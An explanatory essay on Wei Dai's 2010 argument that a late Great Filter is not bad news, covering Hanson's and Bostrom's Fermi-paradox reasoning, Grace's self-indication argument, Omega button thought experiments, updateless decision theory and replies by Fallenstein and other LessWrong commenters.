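# Wei Dai's "Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News"

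## Why a late Great Filter is usually called bad news

The Great Filter, a term the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 1998, is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given piece of dead matter gives rise to a lasting civilization that spreads through space. A filter is early if its main obstacle comes before humanity's present stage, for example at the origin of life, and late if it comes between our stage and expansion into space. Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both hold that evidence for a late filter is bad news, because it means humanity will probably never get much further than it has. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, disputed the label "bad news" in a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, "Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News". There are two arguments for the view he disputed, one based on what scientists might find on other planets and the other based only on the fact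 that we exist.

### The silence of space

Hanson (1998) observes in *The Great Filter* that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that a few adventurous members of a species are enough to open a new one even if the rest stay put. He sees no reason for this to stop at Earth. Some of our descendants would try to settle the planets, then the stars, then other galaxies, and he puts the chance that they start a self-sustaining expansion within a million years at more than one in a thousand. Such an expansion would be hard to miss, because the settlers would rearrange asteroid belts, surround stars with solar collectors and perhaps take some stars apart.

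Astronomers can explain planets, stars and galaxies very well by simple physical processes that don't involve life, so apparently none of the billion trillion stars whose past we can see has produced an expansion of this sort. Hanson lists nine steps in the path to one: a suitable star system, a self-reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled organisms, tool-using animals with big brains, our present condition, and the expansion itself. Biologists have a plausible story about how each of the early steps could happen fairly easily, and technological optimists have one about the last. If all of these stories were true, we should see such expansions, so at least one step must be far harder than it seems.

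Earth's own history is of limited help in finding that step. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, where the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. This person nearly always fails, but in the rare hours when all five locks open, the fourth and fifth take about 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is ten times harder. Evolution on a planet with a limited lifespan is in the same position, at least for steps that depend on repeated trials. Observers can only look back on a history that succeeded, and in such a history the very hard steps all take about the same time, however hard they were. Hanson does find about five roughly equal gaps between the major changes in the fossil record, which fits a past with several hard steps, with the caveat that some of those changes coincided with shifts in the environment. But he cannot tell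 from the gaps whether a step had one chance in a thousand or one in a trillion.

That matters because the silence of space sets a minimum for the whole filter, so the future steps must account for whatever improbability the past steps do not. In a later post, *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson measures the filter in orders of magnitude and estimates that if even a tenth of it lies ahead, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonization. One success among a billion trillion stars is a filter of 21 orders of magnitude, and a tenth of that is 2.1, or about one chance in 125. A civilization could also survive but choose to stay at home, though it would have to stop every would-be colonist forever, and Hanson clearly finds poor odds of survival the more worrying interpretation.

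### Bostrom's hope for a dead Mars

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, drew a conclusion that most people find perverse: he hopes that probes to Mars will find nothing alive, and no fossils either. Suppose a probe found that life had arisen on Mars independently of life on Earth. Two origins in one solar system would suggest that life starts easily and has started millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could then hardly be what keeps the sky silent, and the probability we had placed on it would have to move to the remaining steps, including those ahead of us. (The independence is essential. Microbes that travelled from one planet to the other on a meteorite would amount to one origin.)

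The more complex the life we find elsewhere, the worse the news is. Simple cells took some 1.8 billion years to give rise to complex ones, and as far as anyone knows this happened only once, so Bostrom considers that transition an excellent candidate for the filter. Finding bacteria on Mars would not rule it out. Finding a many-celled organism there would, and a fossil of something like a vertebrate would rule out nearly every candidate in our past. Bostrom thinks such a fossil would be the worst news ever to appear on a newspaper's front page. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) states the general rule that life elsewhere is worse news the closer it is to our own stage, and notes that this holds whether the filter is one hard step or several.

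A late filter would have to stop almost every civilization that reaches our stage. Asteroids and supervolcanoes don't fit, because they would destroy some civilizations and miss others, and the survivors could go on to fill the galaxy. Bostrom's best guess is some technology that nearly all advanced civilizations discover and that nearly always ruins them. Since we have no reason to think we are luckier than the rest, a late filter would probably stop us too.

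This argument doesn't require a special theory of how to reason about one's own existence. Martian fossils are more probable if life starts easily, so finding them should raise our confidence that it does, just as a positive test raises a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis. Bostrom is careful to leave our own existence out of the evidence. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life arose, whether life is common in the universe or very rare, so the fact that life arose on the one planet we have studied closely does not show that it is common. Fossils on Mars would be evidence because we could be here to study Mars whether or not life had ever arisen there.

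How well does the argument survive a proper calculation? Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tried it with N habitable planets and three unknown probabilities:

- r, the chance that such a planet develops primitive life
- s, the chance that primitive life goes on to a civilization like ours
- q, the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to become visible across the universe

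The expected number of visible civilizations is Nrsq. Seeing none multiplies the weight of each combination of values by (1 − rsq)^N, which all but eliminates the combinations in which rsq is much larger than 1/N. Finding primitive life on one planet multiplies the weight by r, and finding a civilization like ours multiplies it by rs. Either discovery favours large values of r, and because rsq has to stay small, the expected value of q falls. Verendel and Häggström got this result when they let the three probabilities vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and again when they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude down to 10^−100, which makes very small values more likely.

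The result reversed when Verendel and Häggström made the three probabilities equal. Life on another planet was then a sign that the universe is friendly to complexity in general, so the expected value of q went up. They consider that assumption too extreme, but they also prove that a less rigid version, which leaves every combination of values possible, can produce the same reversal. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the assumption that the difficulty of the past steps reveals fairly little about the difficulty of the future ones. That seems reasonable when the steps are as different as the chemistry of RNA and the survival of a technological society, but no one has the data to check it.

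NASA (2025) announced that a Martian rock sampled by its Perseverance rover holds a "potential biosignature", a pattern of iron minerals that either microbes or lifeless chemistry can produce. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) concludes that determining which one made the pattern will take laboratory analysis on Earth. In 2026 researchers reported complex organic carbon in the same outcrop, also of unclear origin, according to Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars*. The sample is still on Mars, and NASA has ended its plan to fetch it because of the cost. The agency will start a year-long study of alternatives in January 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026).

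### Grace's argument from our existence

Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that our own existence, which Bostrom set aside, is already strong evidence for a late filter, so we do not have to wait for a sample. Whether she is right depends on which rule one uses to treat our existence as evidence, and two rules dominate the debate.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's existence is evidence for possible worlds in proportion to the number of observers in each that the person might be. In Grace's example, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one person on tails and two on heads. Under SIA, a person who knows only this, and that they exist, should consider heads twice as likely as tails. Many people think this is wrong and would stay at even odds. They can appeal to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people should reason as if they had been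 randomly drawn from the observers in some "reference class" within the actual world. If the reference class is the people in the experiment, the draw produces somebody whichever way the coin fell, so that person's existence is no evidence about the coin.

Grace applies SIA to a toy universe with three planets and three stages of life, where ours is the middle stage. She starts with three possible worlds that she treats as equally likely. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage in each world, and the worlds differ only in where the other two planets stop. Each entry below is the number of planets that reach a stage, and each planet at each stage stands for one observer.

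| Where the filter lies | First stage | Middle stage (ours) | Last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first and middle stages | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between the middle and last stages | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Before we know which stage we are at, we use SIA to weight the worlds by their total populations, 3:5:7. When we learn that we are at the middle stage, we multiply these weights by the share of each world's observers at that stage (1/3, 1/5 and 3/7), which gives odds of 1:1:3. The probability of the world with the late filter started at 1/3 and is now 3/5.

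The totals cancel out, so only the number of observers each world has at our own stage matters. An early filter keeps that number small, while a late filter lets many planets reach our stage before it stops them, so there are more places where we could have found ourselves.

The shift is modest with three planets but grows as planets are added. With N planets, the populations are 3, N + 2 and 2N + 1, the shares at the middle stage are 1/3, 1/(N + 2) and N/(2N + 1), and the final odds are 1:1:N. The probability of a late filter is then N/(N + 2), which is about 98% for a hundred planets and 99.9998% for a million. Even someone who began by thinking each early-filter world a thousand times likelier than the late-filter one would end up, with a million planets, at odds of 500 to 1 in favour of a late filter.

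SSA gives a much weaker result in the same toy universe, and the result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only observers at our stage, everyone in it is at the middle stage in all three worlds, so the odds stay at 1:1:1. This is close to Bostrom's own position. If the class contains observers at all three stages, the odds depend only on the share of observers at our stage in each world, and the late filter has a probability of about 45% with three planets. That figure rises towards 60% as the number of planets grows but never exceeds it.

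Grace's inference has critics, but Hanson agreed with it. He had favoured SIA since the 1990s because it blocks the "doomsday argument", which holds that most members of a growing population live shortly before its end, so we probably do too. But combining SIA with his own Great Filter also predicted doom. In *Very Bad News*, also from 2010, he went through Grace's three worlds, accepted the figure of 3/5 and wrote that he was drastically raising his estimate of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. He added that he was "far more eager to improve our refuges", meaning places where some people could survive a global disaster.

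Rejecting SIA may not be enough to avoid the conclusion. In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared SIA with SSA and with a third rule, which conditions on everything one knows, including one's particular memories. She found that all three tend to imply that human extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, although SSA gives a different result under some parameters.

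## Wei Dai's argument from two imagined choices

Wei Dai posted his reply to Hanson and Bostrom on 4 April 2010. He accepts their assumption that there is a Great Filter somewhere, sets aside the evidence from other planets, and asks which filter we would pick if Omega gave us the choice. Omega is the stock figure in such thought experiments, a trustworthy being that accurately predicts people's choices.

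### A coin toss now or in five years

In the first scenario of *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Omega will toss a fair coin, either one minute from now or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. Your future self makes the choice one day before the later date. Omega predicts that choice and acts on the prediction today.

Your present self should want the late toss. The odds are the same on either date, but if the coin lands heads, the late toss gives everyone five more years, so the expected gain is two and a half years per person.

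Your future self may disagree if, on the last day, they reason from the fact of being alive. If they choose the early toss, it happened almost five years ago and must have come up tails, because humanity is still here, so the danger is over. If they choose the late toss, they have an even chance of dying tomorrow. The early toss looks far better. But Omega can foresee this reasoning, so it tosses the coin within the minute, and your present self loses the guarantee of five more years.

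Wei Dai calls this a time inconsistency, because the same person with the same values prefers the late toss today but will prefer the early one later. He adds that, for anyone who believes in many worlds, the early choice shortens everyone's life in half of the branches where a copy of the person makes that choice. He thinks an ideally rational future self would choose the late toss.

### The button

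The second scenario moves the early date into the distant past. You have a button in front of you. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and flipped a fair coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it set the device to destroy Earth right after you pressed the button if it expected you to press, and destroyed Earth immediately if it expected you to refuse. Pressing therefore amounts to choosing a late filter over an early one.

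The comparison is easier to follow with numbers, though the post has none. Suppose human history so far is worth 1 and the human future is worth 100.

| Coin | Your choice, as Omega predicts it | What happens | Value | Is anyone at the button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Press | Nothing | 101 | Yes |
| Tails | Refuse | Nothing | 101 | Yes |
| Heads | Press | Earth ends just after you press | 1 | Yes |
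| Heads | Refuse | Earth ended a million years ago | 0 | No |

Before the toss, pressing is worth 51, the average of 101 and 1, and refusing is worth 50.5, the average of 101 and 0. Pressing is better by 0.5, half the value of history, because it has a 50% chance of saving history and no chance of losing the future. Humanity has a future only on tails, whatever you do, so the gap would still be 0.5 if the future were worth a million instead of 100. Wei Dai states the only assumption he needs, that human history so far has not been worse than nothing.

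A person who updates on being alive, dropping the possible worlds in which nobody would be standing at the button, gets a different result. Someone who presses would be alive whether the coin landed heads or tails, so being alive is no evidence about the coin, and pressing is still worth 51. Someone who refuses would be alive only if it landed tails, so refusing seems to be worth 101, and this person refuses.

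To see what is wrong with that, we can suppose that Omega plays this game on a thousand Earths and the coin lands heads on 500 of them. If everyone presses, all thousand Earths have their million years and 500 carry on afterwards. If everyone refuses, 500 still carry on, but the other 500 never have any human history. Refusing saves nobody and only ensures that the Earths that lost have no one on them to notice, so everyone who refuses finds that it turned out well.

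Wei Dai thinks a late filter feels worse than an early one because of the same mistake, relying on "subjective anticipation", the habit of expecting particular future experiences as one's own. We can expect to live through a catastrophe if the filter lies ahead, but we can't expect to be among the victims of an early filter, who are mostly beings that never came to exist. Someone guided by anticipation will therefore dread the late filter and be tempted to choose the early one, especially in the button case, where the early disaster is a million years in the past.

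### Updateless decision theory

The year before, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai had proposed an alternative to updating that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision as output. It returns the same output wherever it runs on that input, so choosing an output determines what happens in all of those places at once, including any place where a predictor has worked out what the algorithm will do.

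The agent starts with a list of the worlds that might be real and with preferences about how each of them should go. For each possible output Y, it considers every combined history E of the worlds on the list and computes

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where P_Y(E) is the probability of that combined history if the output is Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. It then chooses the output with the highest total. At no point does it strike a world off the list because of something it has seen. It can safely ignore worlds where its output makes no difference, but it still counts any world where the output does matter, even if it can tell that it is not in that world.

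A UDT agent can still learn in the usual sense. Wei Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent has to state the probability of red before each draw and scores points for accuracy. The best policy is to give the share of red balls among those remaining, so the agent says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The two methods give different answers when a decision has effects in a world that the agent's observations seem to rule out.

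The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you could not commit in advance. Someone who updates on tails sees only a $100 loss and keeps the money. A UDT agent pays because, judged from before the toss, being someone who pays is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950.

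The button works the same way. If the coin lands heads and you are someone who would refuse, no humans exist to make a decision, but your way of deciding still determines what happens to Earth because Omega predicts it. UDT includes that world in its calculation, which gives 51 for pressing and 50.5 for refusing, so it recommends pressing.

The recommendation depends on a very good predictor. If the coin lands heads and Omega wrongly expects you to press, you can refuse and keep both the past and the future, worth 101. If Omega is wrong one time in a hundred, pressing is worth 0.99 on heads and refusing is worth 1.01, so refusing is slightly better. The break-even point is one error in 102, and a more valuable future lowers the error rate at which the two choices are equal. The counterfactual mugging works with a much less accurate predictor, since paying is worthwhile as long as it raises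 the chance of the prize by more than one percentage point.

Also, showing that updating leads to a bad choice does not show that it leads to a false belief. Wei Dai describes the "confusion and irrationality" of reasoning with the self-indication or self-sampling assumption. But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that the self-indication assumption, and one version of the self-sampling assumption, can be justified as rules of belief regardless of how well they work with a particular decision theory. On that view, the button case shows at most that people should not choose by their updated beliefs alone. Under the rules of the game, a person who has refused and thinks the coin landed tails is correct that it did.

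### The exact claim

Wei Dai concludes that, because a rational person would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to treat a late filter as worse news. He is comparing filters of equal strength, since in both scenarios the coin has the same odds whichever date applies. His argument doesn't show that a late filter is good news, or as good as having no filter. When a commenter pointed out that there might be no Great Filter, Wei Dai replied that he had taken the assumption that there is one from the two articles he was answering. He also later admitted he was unsure what purpose calling news good or bad serves.

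He also compares whole universes, and says that one with a late filter has somewhat more life than one with an early filter. If someone outside Grace's toy universe were choosing among its worlds and counted each life as worth having, they would choose the late-filter world, which has the most observers in total and no fewer at the last stage than the others.

Several readers took the scenarios as practical advice. One observed that we can do nothing today about filters we have already passed. Another, CronoDAS, wrote that a person cannot affect a universe in which they don't exist. That is false in the button scenario, because Omega's prediction links the person's choice to such a universe, but we know of no Omega that predicted our choices before deciding how hard to make the origin of life. Wei Dai added a paragraph to the post to say that the scenarios are "not meant to correspond to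 any actual decisions we have to make". He intends them to establish that a late filter is the rational choice and to explain why people feel otherwise. The post's closing argument, that UDT can justify spending on protection against late filters, concerns a real decision and doesn't depend on either scenario.

Another commenter suggested leaving out Omega and comparing an early filter with an equally probable late one. The early filter would prevent human history as well as the galactic civilization we might have built, and most people would agree that this is worse. Wei Dai conceded that this was clearer, but said he also wanted to explain the feeling that a late filter is worse, and for that he needed a case in which a real person might be tempted to choose wrongly.

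### Are the two scenarios alike?

Wei Dai says that the button is "structurally no different" from the five-year coin toss. The argument relies heavily on this claim, because almost everyone will agree about the toss, but only the button resembles our own position, with the early filter already behind us.

One commenter on the post disagreed, calling the first scenario Newcomb-like and the second Solomon-like. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it expects you to turn down a smaller sum, so the outcome depends on a forecast of your choice. In Solomon's problem, a hidden cause such as a gene produces both an act and an illness, so avoiding the act would be a good sign but would not protect you.

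By that test the button is Newcomb-like too, because the date Earth ends depends on a forecast of what you will do. The coin is closer to Solomon's gene. Refusing is evidence that the coin landed tails but cannot make it do so, and someone who refuses for the sake of the 101 is acting to get a good sign.

The commenter's other point is harder to answer. In the first scenario, your present self exists before the toss and can resolve now to choose the late date. In the button scenario, no one was around a million years ago to make such a resolution. *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory* (2010), a reply by a LessWrong user named Benja, uses this difference to argue against pressing the button. Benja agrees that an agent able to rewrite itself should become updateless, because its present beliefs imply that this change would benefit it most. But those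 beliefs already rule out some worlds, and Benja argues that the agent has no reason to make sacrifices for those worlds.

Benja's version of the button replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and gives the decision to an AI. If the digit is even, Omega long ago destroyed Earth if it expected the AI to refuse, or turned Alpha Centauri purple if it expected the AI to press. If the digit is odd, pressing destroys the solar system. The AI's creator can see that Earth still exists and that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so the digit must be odd. An AI that presses would therefore destroy humanity to benefit a world its creator knew was impossible.

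This case is harsher than Wei Dai's, where the person at the button doesn't know how the coin fell and pressing may do no harm. Benja's principle would still recommend refusing in Wei Dai's case, because everyone alive has always known that Earth did not end a million years ago. Benja later came to favor pressing. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) makes the general point that when an agent becomes updateless by committing itself, its commitments depend on what it would have endorsed when it made them.

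In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Nesov described the more ambitious view that UDT needs. On this view, it is correct for anyone, whatever they know or value, to look at a situation as if from before the beginning of time, even if they made no earlier commitment to do so. Whether to press depends on whether one accepts this view. The first scenario can't settle that, because the earlier point of view there belongs to a real person with five years of life at stake. Some would reject the earlier point of view even in that case. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, sees no independent reason to judge whether an agent has won from any perspective except its own at the time. By that standard, a future self who prefers the early toss has made no mistake, even if the present self regrets it.

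### Is there anything left to choose?

A commenter called alyssavance objected that the button offers no choice at all. She considered only the case where the coin landed heads, since nothing interesting happens on tails. Omega never errs, and Earth is still here, so Omega must have predicted that you would press. She argued that you are therefore certain to press and have nothing to decide. She compared this to a hero who is told by a perfect prophet that he will save the universe, and so might as well stay in bed with a magazine.

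The objection goes wrong at its first step, which is to set tails aside. That may be harmless when working out what Omega did, but the person at the button cannot do it, because no one has told them how the coin landed. Being alive rules out only one row of the table for them, heads with a refusal. Heads with a press, tails with a press, and tails with a refusal all remain, so as far as they know, they could still either press or refuse. The hero's position is different because the hero has heard the prophecy. If Omega announced that the coin had landed heads, the person at the button could deduce that they were about to press, and alyssavance would have a much stronger case.

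Omega itself knows what the person will do. A commenter on Benja's post compared this with an ordinary deterministic universe, in which the state of things a million years ago fixes everything anyone does today. People in such a universe would still have to weigh their options and decide, and their decisions would help bring about the fixed outcome. In the button case, Omega's prediction is accurate because it tracks the person's reasons, so Omega would have made a different prediction for a person with different reasons.

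## Whether the right choice tells us what news to welcome

Wei Dai infers which filter is worse news from a claim about which filter to choose. Several commenters on his post, including Hanson, replied that this doesn't follow. The best option to choose can differ from the best news to get, because when we get news we already know other things, including that we are alive.

### Two rankings from one set of figures

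A commenter, FAWS, used the coin to explain the difference. All else being equal, a late toss is better than an early one, but an early toss that definitely came up tails is better than a late toss that could still go either way. So for FAWS, learning that the toss is still to come is bad news and learning that it came up tails is good news, but neither fact determines how anyone should choose.

Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, defined bad news in terms of expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If we have background knowledge X, then learning N is bad news when our expected utility is lower given both N and X than given X alone. The size of the change is the news value of N, and it depends on X as much as on N. McAllister's X includes everything humanity has gained so far, and leaves it far from certain that a filter lies ahead.

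We can apply this to the earlier button figures, where human history so far is worth 1 and the human future 100. Suppose that an early and a late filter are equally likely at first and that each is fatal half the time. That gives four equally likely cases. The total value is 101 or 0 with an early filter and 101 or 1 with a late one, for an average of 50.75. Our survival rules out only the case worth 0. Two of the remaining three cases have a late filter, so the probability of a late filter rises to 2/3, and the average value rises to about 67.7.

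| Background knowledge | Before the news | On learning "early" | On learning "late" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival left out | 50.75 | 50.5 | 51 |
| Survival included | 67.7 | 101 | 51 |

A late filter hasn't struck yet, so it is worth 51 in both rows. Learning that the filter is late is very slightly good news if the background leaves out survival (a gain of 0.25), but bad news if the background includes it (a loss of about 16.7). Both rankings are correct for their backgrounds.

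The gain of 0.25 is a quarter of the value of history so far, so it would stay the same even if the future were worth a million. The loss is a sixth of the value of the future, and it grows as that value grows. Anyone who expects the future to be worth much more than the past will therefore find the second ranking far more pressing, provided they are entitled to use it.

Wei Dai attributes the usual reaction to the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions, but this calculation needs only a much weaker step: dropping the case where nobody is here to hear the news. The two assumptions matter mainly for the starting probability. If we already give a late filter a probability of p, learning that it is late lowers the expected value by 50(1 − p) points. For someone Grace has convinced that p is 98%, the drop is only one point, because they already got nearly all the bad news from her argument.

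Another commenter made the same point with a disease that 99% of people contract and that is thought to kill them by age 20. You are 25 and believe you are safe, but then a scientist discovers that it can kill people up to age 30. That is bad news for you, although in the abstract it is good news that some victims live longer than anyone thought.

### News as a guide to action

Some philosophers have tied news and choice much more closely. According to evidential decision theory, people should prefer the act they would be most glad to learn they had performed. Its founder, Richard Jeffrey, saw no effective difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news" (quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*).

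Jeffrey's rule doesn't give Wei Dai what he needs, because it uses the same beliefs to judge both the choice and the news. People at the button who take their survival into account will still refuse to press it, since refusing is then the better news. Wei Dai, however, derives his choice from the probabilities before the toss and then uses it to judge news that arrives long afterwards.

In that paper, Gallow describes the main complaint that supporters of causal decision theory make against evidential decision theory, which is that it leads people to "manage the news" by favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. Causal decision theorists think people should do what they expect to improve the world they are in. Wei Dai's objection to refusing is similar, since refusing brings good news but means losing human history if the coin landed heads. But a causal decision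 theorist would also refuse, because no present act can change what happened a million years ago and pressing might set off the device.

FAWS also thought that someone who maximizes good news behaves quite differently from a rational agent. Wei Dai asked why a rational agent would want a concept of bad news that could include learning it had made a good decision. FAWS answered that it is rational to see a doctor about a headache characteristic of a brain tumour, and that a tumour diagnosis is bad news that makes the decision look even better. FAWS added that without a concept of bad news, an agent might confuse things that change its expectations with things that change the outcome, and pursue good news by accident.

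### Whose future the news is about

McAllister gave the example of waking up to learn that you got drunk last night, bought a lottery ticket and won. In McAllister's view, buying the ticket was a bad decision, but the news is surely good. Wei Dai disagreed even about this, because in the vast majority of worlds or branches you lost. He thought you could be pleased only if you had stopped caring about the copies of you that lost, and he called such a mind irrational because it is inconsistent over time.

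The commenter wnoise pointed out that those losing copies may not exist, because an ordinary lottery machine might produce the same numbers in every branch that splits off after you decide to play. McAllister agreed that we should care about all the branches, whichever one we are in. On that view, winning is neither good nor bad news if it doesn't change our estimate of how many branches contain winners. But McAllister would still call it good news to learn which of several theoretical possibilities is real, if that raises the expected total across all branches.

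This distinction shows when Wei Dai's ranking of the news is right. Suppose we learn that all of the thousand Earths in the earlier example face the same kind of filter. If it is early, 500 Earths are worth 101 each and the rest are worth nothing, so the total is 50,500. If it is late, the first 500 are still worth 101 each but the others are worth 1 each, so the total is 51,000. There are survivors either way, so someone who cares equally about every Earth should be slightly pleased to hear that the filter is late. Someone who cares only about their own Earth should not be pleased, because its expected value is 101 if the filter is early and 51 if it is late. If there is only one Earth, the two people care about the same thing, and news of a late filter is bad for both once they take their survival into account.

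Hanson's reply to Wei Dai fits this closely. He agreed that late filters are good from a "God-view", but said that for people who know they exist and have passed all the earlier filters, the news that the biggest ones lie ahead is "surely discouraging, if useful". Wei Dai asked whether such discouragement is rational, and suggested that if it isn't, we should perhaps fight it by taking the God-view ourselves. Hanson declined, saying he was "stuck in ordinary decision theory, with less than universal values", and mostly wanted information that would help him make choices for himself and his descendants. What he now calls bad news has little to do with what he might have committed to before the universe began.

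Wei Dai then told Hanson he had realized he didn't really know why we call anything good or bad news, so he might well be wrong. Another commenter had asked why an ideal agent would evaluate possibilities it knows it can't bring about. Wei Dai replied that he should have tried to answer that question before writing the post, and that his claim "may just reflect confusion" about the purpose of the label. He still maintained that ordinary decision theory has obvious flaws, and that being stuck with it is less than ideal even if people can't escape it.

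cousin_it suggested that hope evolved to make us frantic when a lot depends on one uncertain event in the near future, so that we try to influence it. We get just as worked up about lotteries, which we can't influence, because there was no selection pressure against it. If this is right, dread of a late filter is hardly a mistake, because the danger lies ahead and we may be able to do something about it.

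The commenter prase doubted that anyone could live by Wei Dai's view, and asked whether people would really celebrate on learning that a filter they had thought was behind us, one that wipes out 90% of species, will arrive within 50 years. Nick Tarleton answered that caring about other branches doesn't require having matching feelings about them, because "emotions aren't preferences". But prase still thought something was wrong with a person who feels unhappy on learning that the world has moved towards what they prefer.

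### Fallenstein's change of mind

Benja Fallenstein, the Benja of the purple Alpha Centauri, began with a view further from Wei Dai's but eventually adopted one much like Tarleton's. In *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*, Fallenstein held that we should not choose as if we might never have existed, because we know that we do. A later comment on that post explains why this is compatible with being updateless about future coin tosses. Suppose a counterfactual mugging costs $1 to enter before the toss and another $100 on tails, and pays $10,000 on heads. Someone who enters but would refuse to pay on tails wastes the dollar, because Omega foresees the refusal and withholds the prize. Fallenstein called sticking to yesterday's plan the best of the bad alternatives, but did not think this applied to a plan that nobody was around to make a million years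 ago.

Another commenter objected that Omega's model of you also "knows" that Earth survived. If Omega works out what you would do at the button, the person it imagines reasons from being alive too, so your reasoning can't rely on your being the real one.

In 2014 Fallenstein accepted a form of this objection and called the imagined person an "l-zombie", or logical zombie, meaning a human being who could have existed but doesn't. A computer program could reproduce this person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", but nothing ever runs it, so nobody has the thoughts. Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies, since the universe may well be large enough to contain every possible human brain, but found the idea useful for working out when we may reason from our own existence.

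If we could not reason from it at all and the universe were small, we would have to conclude that we were almost certainly l-zombies, because most possible minds would never be realized. Fallenstein avoided this by letting everyone conclude that they exist. Only the l-zombies would be wrong, and no one would experience their mistake.

That defence works only if the mistakes of l-zombies do no harm. Suppose Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads, tells you it landed heads, and asks whether it should create a friendly AI or destroy humanity. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it predicted you would choose on heads. If you reason from what you have been told, you ask for the friendly AI, but people who choose that way doom humanity 999 times in 1,000. When the coin lands tails, the person who hears "heads" is an l-zombie, but Omega still acts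 on its prediction of what that person would choose.

The same is true of Wei Dai's button. If the coin lands heads and you would refuse, you are an l-zombie whose way of reasoning has destroyed Earth. So Fallenstein came to agree that pressing the button is right, even though no one existed a million years ago to commit to pressing it.

But Fallenstein did not think anyone should be happy about it. In the coin case, choosing to destroy humanity is a policy that very probably saves it, but the only person who would feel cheerful about that is the one who really did hear "heads", in the world where humanity is about to die. Fallenstein's advice was to make the choice and "be deeply sad about it", and likewise not to be happy on learning that the Great Filter is later than expected. Fallenstein would use the first row of the table to decide what to do and the second to decide how to feel. Fallenstein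 describes Wei Dai as having argued that a late filter is good news. Wei Dai's actual claim was weaker, but they still disagree.

Another case convinced Fallenstein that updating on one's existence is hopeless as a general way to make decisions. You wake in 2100, and Omega hands you a button that will harm you if you press it. (In Fallenstein's original example the harm was torture, but Fallenstein later agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well.) Omega gives you the button only if humanity is flourishing and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you would not.

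Suppose flourishing and extinction were equally likely beforehand and Omega is wrong one time in a hundred. Given that you have the button, the probability that humanity is flourishing is 99% if you press it and 1% if you don't. But your choice can affect only whether you get the button and whether you get hurt. Humanity's chance of flourishing was 50% all along. Fallenstein called the apparent power to save the world by pressing "anthropic superpowers".

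Fallenstein tried to defend updating by treating it as a matter of values, with an agent assigning zero value to any world where it doesn't exist. This gives the same wrong answer about the superpowers, and it makes the choice depend on where zero is set on the scale of value. With the earlier figures for Wei Dai's button, pressing is still better, by 51 to 50.5. Subtracting 2 from the value of every outcome shouldn't affect the choice, but it lowers pressing to 49 and refusing only to 49.5, because the world without people still counts as zero.

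The superpowers case is weaker evidence against updating as a rule for what to believe. The mistake comes from choosing an act because it would be more favorable evidence about humanity's fate. A causal decision theorist could update on having the button and still not press it, knowing that pressing it saves nobody.

### Doubts about being fully updateless

In a 2014 reply to Fallenstein, Wei Dai wondered whether there was a position in between. People might care less about worlds where they don't exist without being indifferent to them, or they might have both selfish values that change with what they observe and unselfish values that don't. If the counterfactual mugging costs $100 and the prize is only $101, a fully updateless agent still pays, for an expected gain of 50 cents, but someone who cares even slightly less about the other world keeps the money.

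His reason was a problem he had raised in *Where do selfish values come from?*. People seem to care more about themselves than others, and he could not fit this into a consistent theory. One comment on that post describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the copy to choose the two units, but the copy, if also an egoist, will choose the one.

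An agent could avoid such conflicts by freezing its selfish values as they are now. A human might instead decide that their values should never have changed in response to observations, and return to earlier ones, but anyone who goes back to the values they had before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. Wei Dai did not know which to recommend, or whether people should keep their "irrational" decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was not sure updateless decision theory is "even on the right track". The theory turns disagreements about anthropic reasoning into differences of preference, and he asked whether that is correct and where such preferences would come from.

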